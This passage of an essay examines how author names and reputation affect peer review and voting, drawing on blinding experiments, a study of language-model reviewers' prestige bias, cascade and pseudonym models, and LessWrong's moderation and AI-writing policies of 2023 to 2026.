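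A fake positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the abstract quoted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. The size of the effect varied by topic. Fake negative votes had no matching effect because later users tended to correct them. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls this path dependence, meaning that the final score depends on the order in which votes arrive as well as on what voters think.

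The experiment didn't vary authors' names, so its results apply only to what happens after a name has attracted some early votes. The effect could be larger on LessWrong, where an experienced user's vote carries extra weight. Users may also be less likely to correct unfair negative votes on posts than on comments, because people reading a discussion still come across a comment with a bad score, but few see a post that has dropped down the front page. A LessWrong post titled *Meta* brought the study to the site's attention. Its author had once opposed scoring comments at all, but had mostly changed their mind after seeing how well LessWrong's users handled karma.

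Matthew Salganik, Duncan Watts and colleagues used songs to study how far early luck can carry weak work. Some visitors to their music site chose downloads without knowing what others had chosen, which gave a measure of each song's appeal. Other visitors could see the download counts within their own group. Haldar, in *The difference between a herd and a crowd*, quotes the conclusion that the best songs never flopped and the worst never became big hits, but almost anything could happen within those limits. Alignment posts have no such independent measure of appeal.

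### When hiding names changes little

Other studies found small effects, or effects in an unexpected direction. From 1987 to 1989, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. As Tomkins and colleagues summarise it, authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well under both, while authors at middling institutions and from outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Showing reviewers a name therefore does not always hurt people without a prestigious employer.

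Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which hiding names reduced the advantage of prestige by less than the researchers had hoped. Hiding names also made reviewers disagree more about the same paper. When names were visible, reviewers may have agreed partly because they respected the same names. If so, their agreement was not good evidence that they could recognise quality.

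*Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports an experiment in which 530 conference submissions were reviewed both with and without the authors' names. Single-blind reviewers, who saw the names, favoured papers with more senior coauthors. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same in both processes, but much of that difference was noise, so an author rejected by one panel might well have succeeded with another under the same rules.

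An author's name can also suggest race and gender. Williams, in *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, reports on researchers who changed the investigators' names on real grant proposals and found no meaningful difference by race or gender. The US National Institutes of Health removed identifying details from applications by Black and White investigators. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* shows that this halved the gap in scores, but only by worsening the White applicants' scores. Hiding names on a forum could similarly reduce established authors' scores without raising those of newcomers.

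The evidence on newcomers is observational. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers wrote a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own review system, and those that hide names may also be more welcoming to newcomers in other ways.

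A policy change at a single venue is also hard to interpret. After SIGMOD, a database conference, began hiding authors' names in 2001, one analysis found that senior authors did as well as before. Another analysis of the same data, using a more standard statistical test, found that they did not.

Some recent results are more encouraging for supporters of blinding. The British Ecological Society ran a three-year randomised trial at one of its journals, and *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* reports less bias when names were hidden. *The present and future of peer review*, a 2025 review of the evidence, describes such biases as "highly sensitive to context". That seems right, since the bias fairly consistently favours famous people and prestigious institutions, but its size ranges from undetectable to Huber's 43-point gap in rejections, so no single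 figure can be applied directly to LessWrong.

### Language models as reviewers

Researchers increasingly use language models to help with reviews, and a model trained on human writing could easily pick up human habits of deference. *Prestige over merit* (2025, updated August 2026) tests this with a method from hiring studies, in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. The study randomly assigned authors who differed in institution, gender and race to high-quality manuscripts from the physical, biological and social sciences, and had language models act as editors and reviewers.

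When the models saw any author identity, they recommended rejection less often, by about 25% of the average rate. A model that normally rejected 40% of papers would reject about 30%. The prestige of the author's institution mattered most. Papers from low-prestige institutions got lower quality scores in every field, and for the models acting as editors, the penalty remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Women also fared worse relative to men at low-prestige institutions than at high-prestige ones. When the models wrote CVs for the same invented authors, they gave those at prestigious institutions much stronger records, so they apparently treat the institution as evidence of past achievement.

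These were simulated decisions, and the experiment didn't cover machine learning. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites a study of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that found a similar bias among human reviewers towards authors from top-ranked institutions. Because the study was observational, it can't fully rule out that those authors' papers were better.

The audit also leaves out pen names with no institution attached. A model might treat one like a low-prestige address, or it might recognise "janus" or "nostalgebraist" from its training text and grade the post higher. Anyone who uses a language model to sort or grade alignment posts, as the analysts of the EA Forum did, could easily test this by grading each post once with the real username and once with an invented one. Removing the username is just as easy, although a model may still recognise a well-known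 post from its text.

### Hiding names on alignment forums

LessWrong readers have long been able to hide authors' names. An early user wrote an "anti-kibitzer" script that concealed authors and scores, and the original site later built it in. GreaterWrong, another way to view LessWrong, has a button for it. *Modesty and diversity* suggests that readers use such tools to read and vote without seeing names, then reveal the names and adjust their opinions of both the subject and the people. It came with scripts for LessWrong and the EA Forum.

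One user of the early script reported mistaking several strangers' comments for Yudkowsky's and finding good arguments by people the user had dismissed as trolls. On the EA Forum, another user objected to hiding names by default because names help readers decide what to read and make authors accountable. These anecdotes are limited evidence, because people who install such a tool already suspect themselves of bias, and nobody compared their votes with those of similar readers who could see names. LessWrong's first Annual Review also had no comparison group, because it hid names from every voter.

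Nobody seems to have run a randomised test of author names on alignment writing. LessWrong could run one by hiding names in the list of new posts for a random half of its readers and counting how many open each post. If 10% of readers normally open a newcomer's post and hiding names would raise this to 12%, the test would need about 3,800 readers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. LessWrong probably has enough readers for this, and the test could combine data from many posts.

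A harder problem would be that readers can recognize a writer whose name is hidden. Tomkins and colleagues cite work in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the writer had at least 100 earlier publications. Regular LessWrong readers might do as well with a janus essay, just from the vocabulary. Newcomers have no style that readers already know, so hiding names would work better on their posts than on the competing posts by established writers.

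### From a first reading to years of use

These experiments measure how people choose and judge a text in its first weeks or months. The IETF study covers a somewhat longer period, since some drafts took several years to reach publication. None follows a framing through the later stages of uptake. They compare a famous name with an obscure one or with none, and don't test a lasting pen name that readers know well but can't connect to a career.

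The rules of the venue also change how much a penalty matters. A journal paper usually has to satisfy most of its reviewers, whereas a forum post may need only one enthusiast with influence, such as a curator or a blogger with a large readership. In Huber's experiment, 10% of reviewers recommended acceptance or only a minor revision under Inoua's name, and 59% did under Smith's. If p is the chance that a reader is this enthusiastic, and n people read the post and judge it independently, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast is

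1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With five readers, the chance of finding a champion is 41% for Inoua and 99% for Smith. With twenty, it is 88% and almost 100%. A forum post can therefore overcome a harsh reception if enough competent people read it. By the same calculation, an unknown author who gets five expert readers instead of twenty loses more than half of that chance.

Of the measures in these studies, citations of finished IETF documents come closest to measuring long-term uptake. Simcoe and Waguespack found that documents by chairs received more citations from other IETF documents, but no clear difference in citations from patents or academic articles. They tentatively concluded that the IETF wasn't holding chairs to a lower standard, since weaker work should have attracted fewer outside citations. The extra citations from within the IETF could mean that chairs write what other members need, or that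 members like to cite people they know.

Pingbacks also come from inside a community, so they may overstate how much an established author's ideas contributed. Citations in papers by people who don't use the forum would be a useful check.

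## Why readers filter by reputation, and how forums screen unknown authors

Forum readers face more posts than they can read, and unlike the reviewers in the experiments on author names, they haven't agreed to read any particular one. Even someone who cares only about quality therefore has a reason to look at the author's name. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, one reader went through a day's 14 posts and complained about several from one-day-old accounts. Those posts had no summary, so the reader couldn't quickly tell whether they were worth reading.

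### What a skim can settle

An example with invented numbers shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose 20% of posts by known authors are excellent, but only 2% of posts by unknown authors are. A reader skims each post for two minutes before deciding whether to spend half an hour on it. 80% of the excellent posts pass the skim, and so do 10% of the others.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a post is excellent once it has passed. If b is the share of excellent posts in the author's group, the chance is

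0.8b / (0.8b + 0.1(1 − b)).

This is 0.16/0.24, or about 67%, for a known author and 0.016/0.114, or about 14%, for an unknown one. The reader applied the same test to both posts and liked them equally, but only the known author's post is more likely than not to be excellent.

Finding one excellent post among known authors takes about six skims and one and a half full readings, a little under an hour in all. Among unknown authors, it takes more than sixty skims and seven full readings, or over five and a half hours.

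Each reader therefore saves time by sticking to known names, but when everyone does this, the group misses many excellent posts. If unknown authors wrote 900 of 1,000 posts, they would have written 18 of the 38 excellent ones, and nobody would find them. Readers who stop reading unknown authors because they believe 2% of those authors' posts are excellent also won't notice if the true figure is 6%.

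A recommendation can close most of the gap between unknown and known authors. Suppose a trusted person is ten times as likely to recommend a post if it is excellent than if it is not. After the reader's skim, the odds that the unknown author's post was excellent were 16 to 98. The recommendation raises them to 160 to 98, or about 62%, close to the known author's 67%. Janus's list of draft readers and Turner's name beside Pope's could both have worked this way. The calculation assumes that the recommender noticed something the reader missed while skimming. If the same clear opening impressed them both, the recommendation adds much less.

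The skim works only because weak posts usually look weak. Language models can now give almost any post a tidy summary and the right vocabulary. If 40% of the other posts pass the skim instead of 10%, the chance that an unknown author's post is excellent once it has passed falls from 14% to about 4%. Finding one excellent post then takes about 25 full readings. Even the trusted recommendation raises the chance only to 29%. An unknown author who writes as before is now much less likely to find a reader.

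### The Matthew effect

An author's success can attract readers to their later work, which gives that work a better chance of succeeding too. The sociologist Robert Merton described this kind of advantage in "The Matthew Effect in Science" (1968), named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have and takes from those who have not. He drew on interviews with Nobel laureates, who had noticed that colleagues gave them too much credit for papers they wrote with junior scientists. When two people make the same discovery independently, the more famous one also tends to get most of the credit.

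Merton thought this was unfair to the junior scientists but partly useful to science. Nobody can read everything, and a famous name draws attention to work that might otherwise go unread. It does harm when readers treat the name as proof. The physicist Lord Rayleigh once submitted a paper to the British Association, but his name was missing from it. According to his son's biography of him, the committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then decided it had merit after learning who had written it.

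A lasting pen name should benefit from the Matthew effect much as a legal name does, because readers only have to remember the name. The benefit may not extend beyond the community that knows the name, which would explain why a university chapter called nostalgebraist's logit lens "an anonymous blog post".

If readers can check a claim themselves, the author's reputation should matter less for whether they believe it and more for who gets the credit. A famous researcher who repeats a newcomer's result may end up with the citations. This didn't happen with glitch tokens, whose discovery later researchers still credit to two trainees, so the prediction is at best a tendency.

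### Information cascades

Readers can also end up ignoring good work when nobody knows any of the authors. In a 1992 paper on fads and customs, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this happens through information cascades, in which people sensibly ignore their own impressions and copy those who chose before them.

To apply their model to a forum, suppose that a new post is equally likely to be good or bad, and that visitors arrive one at a time. The title and opening lines give each visitor an impression that is right 70% of the time. Each visitor can also see whether earlier visitors read the post, but not why.

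The first visitor goes by their own impression. The second does the same as the first if their impressions match, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both read the post, a third visitor should read it even if their own impression is bad, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The fourth visitor knows that the third would have read it either way, so the third's choice adds no information, and the fourth is in the same position as the third. From then on everyone reads the post. If the first two visitors skip it, everyone after them skips it too.

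If each visitor's own impression is right with probability p = 0.7, the first two visitors start a correct cascade with probability p(1 + p)/2, or 59.5%, and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the process begins again. In the long run, about 75% of cascades are right. The majority of a hundred visitors voting independently would almost always be right, but visitors who watch each other do barely better than one visitor alone.

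Forum readers can change their minds after opening a post, so the model describes the decision to open it better than the vote that follows. The model also overstates unknown authors' chances, because it assumes that every post starts with an even chance of being excellent. If visitors expect only 2% of such posts to be excellent, a good first impression may raise the first visitor's estimate to just 14%, and the visitor may still move on. Later visitors can't see that impression, so a hundred people could each find the title promising without any of them knowing that the others did.

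But cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. In the example, anyone whose judgment is right more than about 75% of the time should trust it over the crowd. People who run an author's code can usually beat that accuracy, and they can publish what they found, which gives later readers more information than another unexplained choice would. Mistaken cascades about checkable claims should therefore end quickly.

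In this model, an author who keeps one pen name also has fairly good prospects. Early luck matters a great deal for any one post, but each new post is another chance, and one success can bring readers back to earlier posts that failed, unless the author used a different name for each.

### When a new name costs nothing

Even a community that wants to welcome strangers has reason to distrust new names. In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modeled people who deal with each other repeatedly and can cooperate or cheat. When everyone keeps the same name, a cheat gets a bad reputation and loses future cooperation, but when people can change names at will, a cheat can return under a new one and look exactly like an honest newcomer.

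Suppose that an author gains g, perhaps in attention, by deceiving readers once, and loses d by going through probation under a new name. Deceiving readers and starting again is worthwhile whenever g is greater than d. If readers trust newcomers at once, d is zero and deception is always worthwhile. Communities therefore treat newcomers worse until they have proved themselves. An honest newcomer goes through this probation only once, while a cheat has to repeat it after every deception. Friedman and Resnick showed that, in their model, no other arrangement does substantially better as long as new names are free.

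They considered two ways to make new names harder to obtain. A community can charge an entry fee, but this also keeps out honest people who can't afford it. Or a trusted intermediary can issue each person a single name for that community, using cryptography so that nobody, including the intermediary, can connect the name to the person.

A pen name should be nearly as trustworthy as a legal name once its owner has completed a probation period, because the owner would have to go through probation again under a new name. This is why it matters that janus and nostalgebraist kept their names for years. Checkable claims reduce the need for probation, because an author gains very little from a false claim if readers test it before relying on it.

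Language models weaken both protections. If new authors must first write a few acceptable posts, someone who can generate them in minutes meets the requirement with almost no effort. The same person can also produce dozens of claims that look checkable, and each takes a reader real time to check.

### How LessWrong reads a first post

For years, LessWrong's moderators accepted nearly anything earnest and readable, though they often downvoted it themselves. That changed in spring 2023, when public interest in AI brought a wave of new users. Ruby, a moderator, explained the reasoning in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), using a rough scale from 0 (spam) to 7 (the work of the very best researchers). The moderators had been accepting everything from level 2 up, and now expected to set the bar somewhere between 2.5 and 4. Newcomers at level 4 no longer ask questions that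 any introduction to the subject answers.

Ruby treated screening as a sorting problem in which a moderator of a given skill can accept fewer bad posts only by rejecting more good ones. The right balance depends on volume, since a site can absorb a few poor posts a day but not ten times as many. Ruby also considered letting everything through and leaving the choice to voters, but by the time a post has a score of −20, it has wasted the time of everyone who opened it to vote it down. Ruby admitted that moderators have "only so-so judgment" and would turn away some people who would have been valuable.

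Moderators now review every new user's first post or comment before it appears. *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023) announced that they would publish what they reject, usually with a reason, so that others can catch the moderators' mistakes. The standard reasons include muddled reasoning, ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, and an introduction that doesn't reveal the main point. Ruby argued that the system should make newcomers less afraid to post, because quick feedback from moderators hurts less than downvotes from a crowd. A new user whose early posts had been poorly received agreed, and would have much preferred a clear rejection.

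The moderators' advice favors first posts they can judge quickly. *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* compares a first post to "an admissions-essay" and recommends stating the audience and the main point in about three sentences. According to *[Feedback please] New User's Guide to LessWrong*, strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Raemon thought new users should post something easier to evaluate before posting fiction, because a moderator can't tell from a few paragraphs whether a story is good and has no time to finish it.

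This advice is sensible, but it suits some kinds of work much better than others. A stranger who submitted an essay like "Simulators" today, very long and full of invented terms, would go against most of it. LessWrong's public log of rejections includes the reason "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags", and new framings are difficult to evaluate almost by definition.

### The flood of machine-written posts

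By early 2025, LessWrong moderators were seeing four or five posts a day that they thought a language model had written. That March, the site adopted *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), which let established users write with a model's help if they added significant value, vouched for every statement and avoided the usual style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they had to spend at least one minute per 50 words. A note on the policy bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

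The time requirement is meant to restore an older balance, in which writing a post took much longer than reading it. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable Use Policy* complains that readers learn a pasted machine answer was not worth their time only after reading it. Gwern would treat such comments as spam and ban the people who post them.

One moderator gave a more practical reason for the rule about style. The moderator had only a few minutes for each new user, so recognising machine prose at sight helped. The moderator added that this had become a lot harder in the previous month or two and might stop working within months.

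In mid-2025 Raemon, in *Raemon's Shortform*, reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting claims that they had awakened a conscious or "emergent" being in a chatbot. A colleague's count put the average nearer eight a day, up from less than one. The team usually had about 30 new users to process each morning, sometimes 60, Raemon said, and probably rejected more than three quarters of them for machine-written text. Raemon warned that these estimates might mix several groups of users. One reader spent 20 minutes asking various chatbots where to publish such a discovery, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

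About eight months later, Raemon wrote that the awakenings had become much rarer and that submissions that were harder to judge had replaced them. These typically described months of machine-learning experiments done with ChatGPT and used plausible terms from interpretability research, but rarely explained why the experiments were interesting. Their authors often admitted having no expertise in the field but claimed to have made an honest effort to check the results. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these submissions were legitimate.

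Other venues had the same trouble. SocArXiv, an open archive for social science papers, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months, starting in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), wrote that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators, give them time to write a policy and encourage authors to find other outlets.

### The rules of 2026

LessWrong revised its LLM policy in 2026. The announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires users to put anything that a model wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block that names the model. The rule exempts light editing, code and help with research. A detection program scores each post, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, which the moderators planned to lower.

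In the announcement, the moderators admit that they had enforced the old rule fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. Established users' posts now go through the same automatic check. But a newcomer's post that consists mostly of labelled blocks still probably won't be approved, while an established author may publish one and see how readers react.

An exchange under the announcement shows how reputation still affects screening. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said he dictated rough drafts, had a model turn them into prose in his style and then edited the result. He thought the rules would have required him to label several of his most popular posts as machine-written. Habryka replied that transcription followed by light editing was fine and that none of those posts looked machine-written to him. Another moderator said the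 detector had given them all a score of zero.

A newcomer who worked exactly as Nanda does might therefore pass the detector too. But Nanda could also explain his method to the people in charge and get a ruling in the discussion. Habryka said he "certainly" didn't trust the many new users who arrive each day to judge whether they could vouch for a machine-edited text. He added that many high-karma users had also been getting this wrong, though less often.

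Even careful recommenders can misjudge such material. Under the same announcement, readers brought up a post about solar storms that the moderators had curated. Its author had used language models for research. A user had shown the post to an expert, who judged most of its plasma physics wrong. A moderator tentatively agreed that it had more errors than he would have liked, but still thought its main thesis was fine. If polished text impresses curators too, their recommendations will no longer favour excellent posts by a factor of ten.

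### The case for strict screening

Moderators can't read 30 submissions a day with the care a journal referee gives one. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, Raemon pointed out that posts have to be reliably true without taking much of the moderators' attention. Raemon guessed that machine-written posts would improve the site only once they matched at least the top half of what its users write, and perhaps the top quarter.

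Another argument is that readers want a post to describe its author's own thinking, as "I was surprised by this result" does. Readers can ask why the author believed something and use the answer to judge how far to trust the rest of the post. If a model invented the surprise, the author has no answer to give, even if the model's prose is excellent.

Strict screening can also help the newcomers who get through. In the invented example, fluent text has reduced the unknown author's chance to 4%. Suppose that moderators now examine every newcomer's post before readers see it, and approve 60% of the excellent ones and 10% of the others. They reject 40% of the excellent posts, but the excellent share of the posts readers see rises from 2% to almost 11%, and the chance after a passed skim rises to about 20%. If readers will spend half an hour on a 20% chance but not on a 4% chance, excellent newcomers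 get more readers in total with the strict filter than without it. This argument depends on moderators seeing something that a reader's skim misses. If they rely on the same signs, such as clear prose and familiar terms, they reject good posts without making the rest much more trustworthy.

### The case that it loses good outsiders

Some people are at a disadvantage because of how they write. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a non-native speaker with a TOEFL score above 90 objected that the site demands polished English but forbids the tool that would help them write it. They said the ideas were their own, but they needed a model to check grammar and technical terms. A moderator answered that, at worst, such authors were back where they had been before language models existed, and that nobody had time to investigate who deserved an exception. The same goes for people who cite a disability.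 Another non-native speaker saw no problem in risking a few grammar errors or asking a friend to read the draft. The rules do allow light editing, at least for established users, but the moderator's comparison doesn't account for the higher standards newcomers now face.

AI detectors also make errors. In *A Letter to the Editor*, a newcomer who signs as Richard reports that QuillBot and GPTZero rated three of his papers as 55% to 70% likely to be machine-written, though he had used no AI. He thinks orderly, formal prose raises the scores, so a site that values careful argument may reject the people who are best at it. A LessWrong moderator's comment mentions a different program, Pangram, and his results may not apply to it.

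The detector's false positive rate matters a great deal at LessWrong's volume. Suppose that 30 new users submit something each day and that a quarter of the submissions are human-written. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of the human work, it rejects about 270 genuine newcomers a year. Richard says independent studies often find rates at least that high. At 1%, which he says many vendors claim to stay below, it rejects about 27. If 2% of the human-written posts are excellent, the site loses five or six excellent posts a year at the higher rate and one every two years at the lower rate. That would be a small loss beside the thousands of posts written each year, unless one of the lost posts was as important as "Simulators".

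People with odd but correct findings are at particular risk of being screened out. Raemon's description of suspicious new submissions, with unfamiliar authors, interpretability terms and a surprising experiment, would also have fitted Rumbelow and Watkins in 2023. But they had the support of a mentoring programme, and a moderator could have checked their claim in a minute by asking a chatbot to repeat a string. Moderators have no equally quick way to check a broad framing.

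Complaints from rejected authors don't show how often forums misjudge original thinkers, because confused authors would also feel shut out and write much the same complaint. In *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, for example, an outsider accuses the field of gatekeeping after a rejection and a ban. One reply called the thoughts in the rejected post "pretty scattered".

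To better estimate how many good posts moderators reject, researchers could draw a random sample of 400 rejected posts, mix them with accepted ones, remove the names and ask specialists to grade them all. At the rates Raemon gave, moderators reject around 8,000 new users a year. If 1% of the rejected posts were good, the sample should contain about four good posts, and the full year's rejections about 80. Nobody seems to have tried this, although most of the rejected material is public, so researchers would hardly need the moderators' permission.
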